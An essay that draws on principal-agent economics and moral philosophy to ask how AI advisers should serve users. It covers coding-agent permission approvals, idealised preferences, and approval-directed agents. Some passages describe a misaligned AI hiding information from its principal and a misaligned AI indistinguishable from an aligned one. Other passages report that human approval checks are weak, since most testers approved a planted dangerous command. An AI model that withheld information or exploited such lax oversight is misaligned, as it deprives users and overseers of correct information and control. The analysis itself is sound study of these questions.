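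The agent has less reason to investigate if she is likely to know best and overrule him, so close supervision reduces his initiative. Giving him the formal right to decide restores it, but she loses control of the decision. For the same reason, Aghion and Tirole concluded that a well-designed organisation always runs somewhat overloaded. A boss with too many people to supervise has to approve some bad projects, but her staff work harder to find good ones.

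An AI adviser probably changes that bargain. How thoroughly an AI investigates depends on its training and computing budget, and there is no obvious reason why it should investigate less thoroughly because its user might say no. If so, a user can inspect and overrule it as much as she likes without reducing its effort, which removes a main reason for giving up the formal right to decide. Overload would then bring her no benefit, and there is more of it because an AI can produce decisions faster than anyone can read them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI in management and warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

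Literal instruction-following produces the opposite failure. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal still benefits from what her agent knows. The farmer's literal assistant proposes nothing, so the farmer has both formal and real authority but acts on worse information than the assistant has.

Their model also shows when an agent would rather keep the principal uninformed. Suppose he could give her something that made checking easier. If she then chooses her favourite project, he receives only a share β of his private benefit. If she stays ignorant, he receives the full benefit whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e. So he helps her only if β is greater than e. An AI with aims of its own that knew the answer 95% of the time would want to inform its user only if her choice gave it more than 95% of what it wanted. An AI without such aims gains nothing by hiding information,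 but the user may not know which kind she has.

### Taking advice or handing over the decision

A principal who knows less than her adviser can ask him what he knows and then decide, or let him decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that she does better to let him decide as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher explain that communication loses information and delegation avoids that loss.

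Suppose the farmer has chosen her site and the driller knows how deep the water is, but she knows only that every depth from 0 to 100 metres is equally likely. He charges by the metre, so he wants to drill 10 metres deeper than necessary. Her loss is the square of the error in metres. If she believed any depth he named, he would add 10. If she learned to subtract 10, he would add more, and soon his exact figures would be useless to her.

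In the standard model of such talk, he can credibly tell her only whether the water is shallower or deeper than 30 metres. She then drills to 15 metres or 65 accordingly. If the water is at exactly 30 metres, he would like to drill to 40, midway between the two, so he prefers 15 when the water is shallower and 65 when it is deeper, and has no reason to lie. Her average loss is 308. If she lets him choose the depth, he always drills 10 metres too far and she loses 100. If she ignores him and drills to 50 metres, she loses 833 on average. Letting him choose remains best until his bias reaches about 29 metres, and beyond that she should ignore him.

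Dessein found that a principal who keeps a right of veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless her conflict of interest with the agent is extreme.

The driller's problem has a range of possible answers, but *Accept or Reject* analyses the simpler case in which the principal can only say yes or no. The adviser recommends the good projects and some bad ones, but few enough bad ones that accepting his recommendations is still worthwhile for her on average. If she has no information of her own, the result is the same as if she had delegated the decision to him. Deimen and Szalay reached a similar conclusion in another model, where the informed party gets its way whoever has the formal right to decide.

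Dessein's case for delegation depends on an adviser who slants his advice. An assistant that wanted only what the farmer wants would have no reason to slant its advice. The only loss from advising her would then be the time she spends reading, which is why the result of warning her came within 8 of the result of deciding for her. This weakens the argument for handing decisions to a well-aligned AI, at least where its reasons are short enough to read.

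It can also show her the borehole records. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it and soft if she has to take it on trust. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats AI answers that don't have to be verifiable as cheap talk, meaning messages the sender loses nothing by sending. Work that looks careful and well organised used to be some evidence of effort and competence, but an AI can produce it without either.

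The farmer knows how the driller is paid and can work out how far to discount the driller's advice. The problem is harder with AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classic models assume the principal knows her agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned. In that model, a misaligned AI sends the same mix of messages as an aligned one would, so the designer cannot use the mix to tell them apart.

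In Herrmann and colleagues' own account, the principal weighs three uncertain things: how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it but not to her. They prove that it is rational to let an agent make every possible decision only under very strict conditions. Even if the agent shares her values, she must trust it totally, meaning that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t as well. If its values may differ from hers, they must be almost perfectly aligned. For a single kind of decision, the requirements are much looser, and superior accuracy can make up for considerable misalignment. The farmer could therefore sensibly let the assistant choose drilling sites without letting it run the farm.

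### What an approval shows

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, have made the yes-or-no decision routine, because many of them ask for permission before an action that might do damage. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. The company took this as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex, but it had an interest in that conclusion because it was announcing an automatic check to replace most of them.

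A user's 97% approval rate doesn't show how carefully she checks requests unless we also know how many she would refuse if she understood them. Suppose she would refuse 3% and catches them all. She approves 97%. If she would refuse 20% but catches only 15% of those, she still approves 97%.

Approving requests without reading them can also be reasonable. If one request in 1,000 would cause a loss of 5,000, a perfect check of each request is worth 5. If understanding a request takes time and attention worth 20, the user is better off approving them all. Over a day with 200 requests, she runs an 18% risk of approving at least one harmful action, but checking them all would still take time and attention worth four times the expected damage. This counts only her own losses. An employer or a customer whose data she puts at risk might want her to read every request.

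Measuring care directly requires planting requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and partway through each session changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the requests than people at work. But a clearly dangerous command takes little effort to recognise, so the effort of checking can't explain why so many missed it.

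The same users who approved almost every command rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Plans are in ordinary language, come up less often than commands and determine much of what follows, so reading them takes less effort relative to the work it might save. They also concern what the user wants, which she knows better than Claude Code does.

Users often can't tell from a command how much work it would take to check it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission requests show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The request takes a second to read, but finding out what the script does may take half an hour. Of the 290 reports the paper collected about agents and users' files, 80 involved users who had let actions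 through automatically, and 31 involved requests that gave too little information to judge.

People also approve more as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code switch on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

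Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks less carefully as her agent gets better, so justified trust would also produce fewer comments. The researchers would need to know whether the agents' code had improved to separate the two explanations, and they had no direct measure of that.

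Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that people do not just weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of the answers fit a sensible calculation. Developers were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review (21%), and most likely to do so for internet access and connections to outside tools (36%). But developers of safety-critical systems, who have the most to lose, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The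 difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show what causes what, but rational ignorance predicts that developers with more at stake or more awareness of the risks would review more closely.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

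Outside programming, too, people check unevenly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they checked AI answers according to how serious a mistake would be, much as the theory recommends. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when its answers take more effort to check. But people may skip even easy checks. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often people clicked on the sources that chatbots cite. ChatGPT's users had the highest click rate, at only about 12%, and satisfaction was high across most systems. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who had fact-checking tools did not use them, or checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

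*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which approval counts as real only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation. A user who can't read a command can still reject it, but has little basis for doing so.

A system that learns to stop asking about whatever a user always allows may misjudge what that user wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may come from fatigue. They also recommend that systems distinguish between what an agent has permission to do and what the user intended. Refusals are ambiguous too, since a user who rejects one command may object to that command or to the whole approach.

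Even someone who checks a command carefully can approve it because of a mistaken belief. The programmer who wrongly thinks a package is missing will understand the command to reinstall it and approve it.

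## What a person would choose with fuller understanding

The programmer would have refused that command if he had known the package was already on his machine. Moral philosophers were making claims of this kind long before AI assistants existed, to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. On what they call full-information accounts, a person's good is what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

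1. What is good for a person depends on what that person wants.
2. People's actual wants can be bad guides to their good, because people lack facts, confuse them or don't think about them.
3. Knowledge, imagination and sound reasoning would correct these faults without bringing in anybody else's values.
4. So what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, could vividly imagine the consequences and reasoned without error.

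The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge how well someone's life goes can't be completely alien to that person's own. But people's desires can be based on ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. If she gets what she wants, the marriage will fail. People can also miss something good because they don't want it, like a man who would love pineapple but has never tried it.

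Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He defined a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully imagined them. Imagination matters because a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer for years without wanting cigarettes any less.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the idea of choosing with fuller understanding into something closer to a procedure. In what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him at the age of four might lose the aversion if he thought often enough about how rarely dogs bite. Brandt counted only the information available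 in the person's own time. Don Loeb objected in 1995 that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. A smoker's desire to smoke could have survived Brandt's test in 1900, even though smoking was harmful to him.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, dropped the limit on information and changed the last step. He imagined giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. He then asked what the resulting person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

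Railton didn't simply ask what A+ wants, because A+ knows everything and so has different needs from A. A+ doesn't want more information, so if his wants determined what was good for A, information would be no good to A either. A+ would also have no use for a detective novel, though A might love one.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which tourists often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, even with the homesickness. He would therefore want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place.

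Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Even if Lonnie convinced himself that he needed milk, he would feel no better.

In Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks. Lonnie-Plus picks them out because he knows those facts, but his verdict doesn't make them good for Lonnie. Railton compared this to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and estimates a one-in-five chance that a piece of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The physicist's estimate is explained by those laws and conditions and doesn't itself explain anything about the uranium. An assistant trying to help Lonnie can therefore check him for signs of dehydration without having to simulate an all-knowing Lonnie.

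Railton thought that a person who became vividly convinced that he wouldn't want something on full reflection would feel this as a reason against pursuing it. He admitted that neither reason nor logic requires this response and that it may be "merely psychological". He also accepted that some people might turn out to have an interest in things that others find repulsive. And he foresaw that giving someone all that knowledge may disturb his psychology and so change the interests one is trying to discover. Even asking people about their preferences tends to affect the answers.

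### How far the imagined person is from the real one

Yudkowsky intended extrapolation for all of humanity, but his account begins with three changes to one person, who knows more, thinks faster, and is more the person they wished they were. The first two changes resemble Railton's and cover the examples of Fred's diamond and the banana on its ropes. The third goes further because it can remove a desire that involves no mistake about the facts.

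Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That hope would grow stronger over the years, and if Fred hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. This conclusion requires him to favour Fred's hope over Fred's hatred, although both belong to Fred.

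Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how uncertain or remote an extrapolation is. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

Spread is the unpredictability of what a person would want. For example, there might be a 30% chance that somebody will want a banana tomorrow, depending on random events, unknown facts or a calculation too long to carry out. A wish to be a better person can increase spread if the person is unsure what kind of person to become. It can also reduce spread, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone who can't decide between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

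Muddle is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about bananas if he would complain indignantly at not getting one but wouldn't want it once he had it. Fred would be muddled about the diamond if he refused to consider that it might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still bewildered and indignant when box A turned out to be empty.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. In the case of Fred and box B, the distance is short. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect, as Fred would in the case of Steve. At a long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

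The distance between what a person wants now and what they would want with fuller understanding depends on the question as well as the person. Yudkowsky asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. The distance is large because Fred would need years of study to answer, and the spread is large because different possible Freds would write different code. But it takes almost no extrapolation to see that Fred wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

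Yudkowsky therefore gave prohibitions more weight than commands when distance and spread are large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle grew too large, he wanted a young AI to stop guessing and consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

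These measures suit cases where there is a right answer about what the person would choose with fuller understanding, even if it is hard to find. Several philosophers have argued that full-information accounts often have no such answer.

### The same facts, told differently

One difficulty, which David Velleman raised in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", is that the same facts can move a person differently depending on whether they are presented as figures, a picture or a story. Requiring the person to imagine the facts vividly doesn't determine which presentation to use, and different presentations might lead to different desires.

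*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Suppose a patient would choose surgery if told that 90 of 100 patients survive it, but refuse if told that 10 of 100 die. Both statements fully inform her about the risk, so there is no single answer to what she would choose if she knew the risk.

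The farmer choosing where to drill doesn't have this problem. She wants only water, so once she learns that it is at site B she will drill there, whether she learns it from a map or a sentence. The patient has to weigh a chance of death against whatever the operation would give her, and knowing the figures doesn't settle that choice. So Velleman's objection applies to ordinary medical and financial choices as well as to remote speculation. An assistant can partly answer it by giving the patient both versions. The wording doesn't matter if she makes the same choice under each. If her choice changes, the assistant can't take either of her first answers as the informed one, though she may still settle on one after seeing why it changed.

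### Comparing whole lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, chiefly because of what a person would need to know to compare the lives open to them. A woman judging whether she would be better off as a nun or a trader may need to know what each life is like from the inside. If descriptions are not enough, the imagined adviser would have to live both lives to compare them.

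One version of the adviser lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all. But what a life is like can depend on what the person living it doesn't know. Somebody who has spent forty years on a trading floor can't experience life in a convent as a woman who never left her village would. The other version forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This adviser has experienced each life as it is, but she judged the alternatives differently in each one, and she still has to decide which of those judgements to trust.

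In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati raised related doubts about what she called the Ideal Advisor. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati argued that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual one, and she doubted that a single person could appreciate every life. For instance, the temperament someone needs to appreciate solitude may prevent them from appreciating a crowded house.

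Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. For example, a timid woman may hold courage as an ideal although little in her present motivation moves her toward it. Beaulieu (1997) partly answered Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. He replied that the woman's ideals are part of her motivations, so her fully informed adviser starts from them too. He also argued that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different points of view.

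In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern summarises other replies to Sobel. Anton Tupa denied that an adviser must adopt the point of view of a life to assess it. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to break ties, and accepted a ranking that was accurate but not perfectly precise. People can't rank every flavour of ice cream precisely either. Mark Murphy suggested that a theory might escape the criticism by requiring less than full information.

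Gwern replied that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs. A theorem in computer science shows that no program can answer every question of certain kinds about what other programs will do. If such questions can arise in a person's life, every finite adviser will sometimes be wrong, whatever moral theory it follows. Gwern argued that the objection therefore gives no special reason to reject this theory, because it would defeat every other theory too.

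That answer works if the adviser is a source of evidence, but not if her verdict defines what is good. The philosopher David Enoch illustrates the difference with a watch. People replace a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch shows it more accurately. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to replace the batteries. Likewise, an adviser can be mistaken only if something other than her verdict makes a life good. Railton can say that the facts about the person and their circumstances do this. But where those facts don't favour one life over another, he can't say which of two disagreeing advisers is wrong.

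Imprecision is less of a problem for an AI assistant than for a definition, because an assistant needs only useful estimates. One commenter on Gwern's summary pointed out that a day spent with a good book is clearly better than a day spent being beaten by angry baboons. Another replied that anybody can see that some computer programs will halt, although no method can determine this for every program. Both are right, so Sobel's objection applies to some choices but not others. It doesn't affect Lonnie's choice of drink, because Lonnie-Plus is comparing two afternoons of the same life and knows Lonnie's tastes. It matters when somebody asks an assistant whether to have children or enter a convent, because the experience would change the standards they later use to judge the choice.

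### Which better-informed self?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes eight people whose attitudes seem open to correction. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring if he knew. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money could save several lives through a malaria charity, and he would donate it if he pictured those lives more vividly. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, so she loses money by trading holiday tickets in a circle. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't.

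Of the eight, only Alfred is simply mistaken about how to get what he wants. Denny already has the facts. Correcting Francene would require deciding which of her preferences to drop, and correcting Harriet would require ranking her wish about her desires above the desire itself. Carlsmith wonders whether too much of the appeal of an idealised self comes from people confusing it with simply removing errors like Alfred's.

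Full information would also change a person more than it might seem. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The light computes something he can't explain to ordinary Joe, though he says it is a little like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculous mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But a successful brainwashing would also leave him convinced of whatever it taught him, so his future agreement doesn't show that the process was good.

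An ordinary book can raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. His better-informed self would be missing something if he hadn't read the book, but if he had, he would be an egoist who said it had opened his eyes. If he reads other books first, he may end up with different values again.

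Somebody therefore has to choose the process of reflection, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing it. The facts alone can't settle the choice, because they don't determine how much weight to give intuitions against general principles, or calm judgement against passionate judgement. The choice could be based on a person's present attitudes, but people have conflicting attitudes about how to reflect, and this method makes their present opinion about reflection impossible to criticise. Basing it on the person's idealised attitudes makes the account circular. A process that turned people into paperclip maximisers could easily leave them approving of it, so their approval is too easy to obtain to justify the process.

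He also tried specifying the process in detail. Ten copies of him might think for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. But a hundred copies, or a billion years, or somebody to check the checkers seemed better, and he couldn't find a point at which to stop.

One reply is that the different processes may converge. Railton gave two reasons for some optimism. People generally have definite ideas about how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and a large change might be a series of small ones, if their order makes no difference in the end. And if people with similar beliefs also tend to have similar desires, then determining all of a person's beliefs might determine most of their desires. He called both conditions a "big 'if'". Carlsmith's altruist suggests that the order sometimes does make a difference.

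A person's possible selves need not agree on everything for their agreement to be useful. Carlsmith noted that hardly any of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and that most of them might agree on a great deal. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argued that if some informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Another suggestion is to improve the conditions for thinking in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking the next, instead of leaping to a distant self. Carlsmith considered that a reasonable process to defer to. He concluded that a person can consult as many imagined selves as he likes, but none has authority over him unless he chooses to give it.

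Christiano had made a related concession in the discussion of short-term preferences under *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He didn't define a person's "actual preferences" as whatever they would say after idealised reflection. He wrote that the two could differ if his reflecting self were selfish and had values opposed to his present ones, and that there might be no process of reflection that always got the answer right. Suppose a man who now gives away a third of his income would keep it all after a thousand comfortable years of thought. He has made no factual mistake about his donations, and an AI that cancelled them because of this prediction would be serving a future version of him that he might despise.

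Christiano still thought reflection was the best method available, because anyone who found a better way to capture actual preferences could make it part of the reflection. That is a good reason to keep improving the process, but it only works if someone can recognise an improvement. The generous man might think his reflection should have protected his generosity, but his selfish later self would disagree.

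These objections apply when the process that informs a person can also change what they want. Long reflection can nearly always do this, and so can a single vivid photograph. The objections don't affect the cases of Fred's diamond or the farmer's well. Fred wants the diamond before and after he learns where it is, so only his belief changes, and every plausible version of a better-informed Fred would ask for the same box.

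### People who don't yet know what they want

All of these accounts begin with someone who wants something, even if the want rests on a mistake. But people often ask for help before they have a definite aim. A woman might ask an assistant to write a eulogy for her father before she has decided what she wants to say about him. Learning more facts would not settle this for her, and she would normally work it out by writing and rewriting.

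*Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) argues that AI systems respond badly to people who are still working out what they want. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him, then falls asleep while it floods the room. People usually begin a complex task with an abstract goal and make it concrete as they work. A language model trained to follow instructions tends to treat the first request as a finished specification and return a polished result. To produce it, the model makes choices the person hasn't yet considered, such as whether a eulogy for a father should be about his career or his garden.

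According to the paper, machine learning research mostly treats a user's intention as fixed but hidden, so that a few good questions will bring it out. But research on human-computer interaction has found that people form their intentions partly by using a tool and comparing what it produces. Clarifying questions help when the person already knows what they want. If the daughter doesn't yet know whether she prefers the career or the garden, and the assistant asks her, she may just pick one so she can continue.

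Jo and colleagues describe three ways this goes wrong and propose a measure for each. One is premature execution, which means carrying out a request before the person has formed the intention behind it. To measure it, they multiply how firmly the AI commits to a result by how unclear the user still is and by how much revision follows, then add up the scores over the conversation. If, on scales from 0 to 1, the assistant's commitment is 0.9 and the daughter's clarity is 0.2, and she then spends three hours revising, that step scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 3, or about 2.2. But if she gives up and reads out the draft unrevised, the score is zero. The measure therefore misses people who settle for something they would have rejected after more thought, which is one of the outcomes that worry Jo and colleagues most.

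False satisfaction occurs when help feels successful at the time but works against the person's longer-term goals. Its score is the drop in the person's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and a later date. If the daughter rates the eulogy 9 out of 10 that evening and 5 a month after the funeral, the score is 4. The later rating is rarely available because someone has to go back and ask for it.

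Anchoring means the AI's early suggestions shape the person's later thinking and keep them from exploring alternatives. The proposed measure compares the final text with each of the AI's earlier outputs. A close match with the first draft may mean that the writer was anchored to it, or only that the draft was good.

Jo and colleagues tested two existing methods for making models more collaborative, using examples from writing, education and advice. CollabLLM often produced complete texts before the user had faced the main decisions. STaR-GATE, which trains models to ask clarifying questions, tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary ones. This was a qualitative check, not an experiment with users, so it doesn't show how often such help harms people. Jo and colleagues propose an assistant that works out which stage of the task the person has reached and adapts its help to suit. For the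 eulogy, it might first ask the daughter for memories, then help her arrange them, and write a draft only when she knew what the speech was about.

A person with only a half-formed aim can still rule some things out. The daughter knows before she starts writing that she doesn't want to lie about her father or humiliate her mother, much as Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer would reject a solar system of paperclips. An assistant can extrapolate those objections reasonably well, but it has much less evidence for choosing between the career and the garden.

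### When the help changes the judge

If a person has no settled wish beforehand, an obvious alternative is to ask afterwards. Kanwal and Tran include such a test in their proposal, which treats preferences as something that an AI's behaviour alters over time. They call it reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events, including what the AI did and how the person changed, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at the end of it. The AI's conduct is acceptable only if

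D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back with those final preferences, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D is high if the person would now prefer some readily available change to what happened. The value of D depends on when the person looks back, since a student may resent a hard course in May and be grateful for it ten years later.

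The test catches false satisfaction when the person regrets the result in time. But an AI can pass it either by doing what the person will endorse or by changing the person until they endorse what it did. It can do the second without deceiving them. Psychologists have found that people often value an option more after choosing it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. The daughter is in that position. If she reads out the speech about her father's career, she may come to feel that his work was what mattered most in his life, but she might have felt the same about his garden if the speech had been about that. Carlsmith's complaint that self-ratification is easy to get therefore applies even to an ordinary writing task.

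Kanwal and Tran recognise the danger and add other conditions. One, which they call epistemic integrity, forbids an AI from increasing the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It does not apply to moral disagreement. The condition rules out winning approval with false statements, but it does not rule out a draft about the father's career in which every line is true.

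Another condition directly limits the AI's influence on a person's preferences. The designer sets a limit on how far the person's expected preferences under the AI may diverge, at any step and in total, from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard for someone whose preferences were already heading towards addiction or violence.

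Their formula has another weakness: it compares only averages. If the daughter's preference is scored from 0 (entirely the garden) to 1 (entirely the career), she might end up at 0.5 without help. An assistant whose first draft is equally likely to be about either subject might push her to 0.1 or 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the formula shows no influence, even though the assistant has decided what she will say. A measure that compared the full range of outcomes would detect this influence.

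The meaning of extrapolation in such a case depends on whether different help would have led her to the same later judgement. To test this, we could imagine two copies of the daughter, one starting from the draft about the career and the other from the draft about the garden. Each finishes her speech, thinks it over for a month and then reads the other's. If both prefer the speech about the garden, the daughter had a preference that an assistant could have discovered, even though she couldn't have stated it at the start. If each prefers her own, the first draft created the preference that the assistant would later claim to have predicted. Two copies of the farmer, by contrast, would agree about where the water was whichever site they drilled first.

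Nobody can copy the daughter to see how she would respond to different drafts, but researchers could randomly assign different first drafts to many people and check whether what they later endorse depends on the draft they received. If it does, an assistant can still try to predict how a person would want to reach the decision, such as whether the daughter would rather make her own notes before seeing a draft. She may well have had a view about that before the conversation began.

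## Acting on what a person would approve after long thought

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano proposed an AI named Arthur that, before every decision, estimates the rating a human named Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an AI approval-directed, in contrast to one that pursues a goal.

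Arthur picks the action a with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)]. R(a) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give the action after considering it, and E averages over the ratings Arthur thinks Hugh might give. In one version, R(a) is the rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

Suppose Hugh is the programmer who asks Arthur to reinstall a package that is already on his machine. Hugh would rate reinstalling it highly now, but after looking into the problem for an hour, he might rate that 0.1 and rate pointing the program at the right environment 0.9. Arthur would do the second, or explain the mistake first if Hugh would rate that higher. Arthur treats the request as evidence about Hugh's ratings and has no separate duty to carry it out.

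Hugh doesn't have to do this thinking, because Arthur only predicts the result. Christiano imagined Hugh relaxing on the beach while many Arthurs worked for him. The Hugh whose decision Arthur predicts can also think for far longer than the decision is worth. A real farmer won't spend a month reading borehole records to choose a drilling site, but her assistant can try to predict what she would conclude if she did. This saves her time thinking but doesn't replace gathering information, because the assistant can't predict what a hydrologist's survey would show unless it already has evidence about where the water is.

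An AI that does what a person would approve after long thought is limited by whichever is weaker, its own ability or the person's judgment. Suppose Arthur, the AI, is playing chess and finds a queen sacrifice that wins in twenty moves, but Hugh, the person, would still call it a blunder after hours of study. Arthur will play something else. If Hugh would eventually spot a winning move that Arthur can neither find nor predict, Arthur will miss it.

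Christiano suggested ways to raise this limit. Hugh could rate smaller decisions than a chess program's final move, such as which line of play it should examine next. If the imagined Hugh thought carefully about billions of these steps, the whole system could play much better than he does. Arthur could also help Hugh judge better, and Hugh could then oversee a more capable Arthur.

### What the judge has to know

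In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argued that judging an action is much easier than judging the future it leads to, even though actions matter largely because of their consequences. A person rating whole futures would have to evaluate billions of years of history, including worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. That person would probably need to know more than humanity yet knows and become radically different and wiser. A judge needs to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more", to rate its actions well enough to guide it.

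His example is close to Fred's problem, except that the AI chooses. One of two boxes holds a diamond, and people could work out which if they reflected for long enough. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box B. A judge who has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long will also favour box B, so an AI that predicts the judge's opinion will pick the same box as an AI that predicts where the diamond is. Both will be wrong 30% of the time, which is the best they can do with that evidence.

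If this is right, approval-direction avoids many of the objections to idealised selves, because its judge is an ordinary person with a lot of evidence rather than a vastly more intelligent being. The argument is strongest where the facts settle the choice, as they do with the diamond. It is weaker for the woman writing her father's eulogy, because her assistant's knowledge would not settle what she wants to say.

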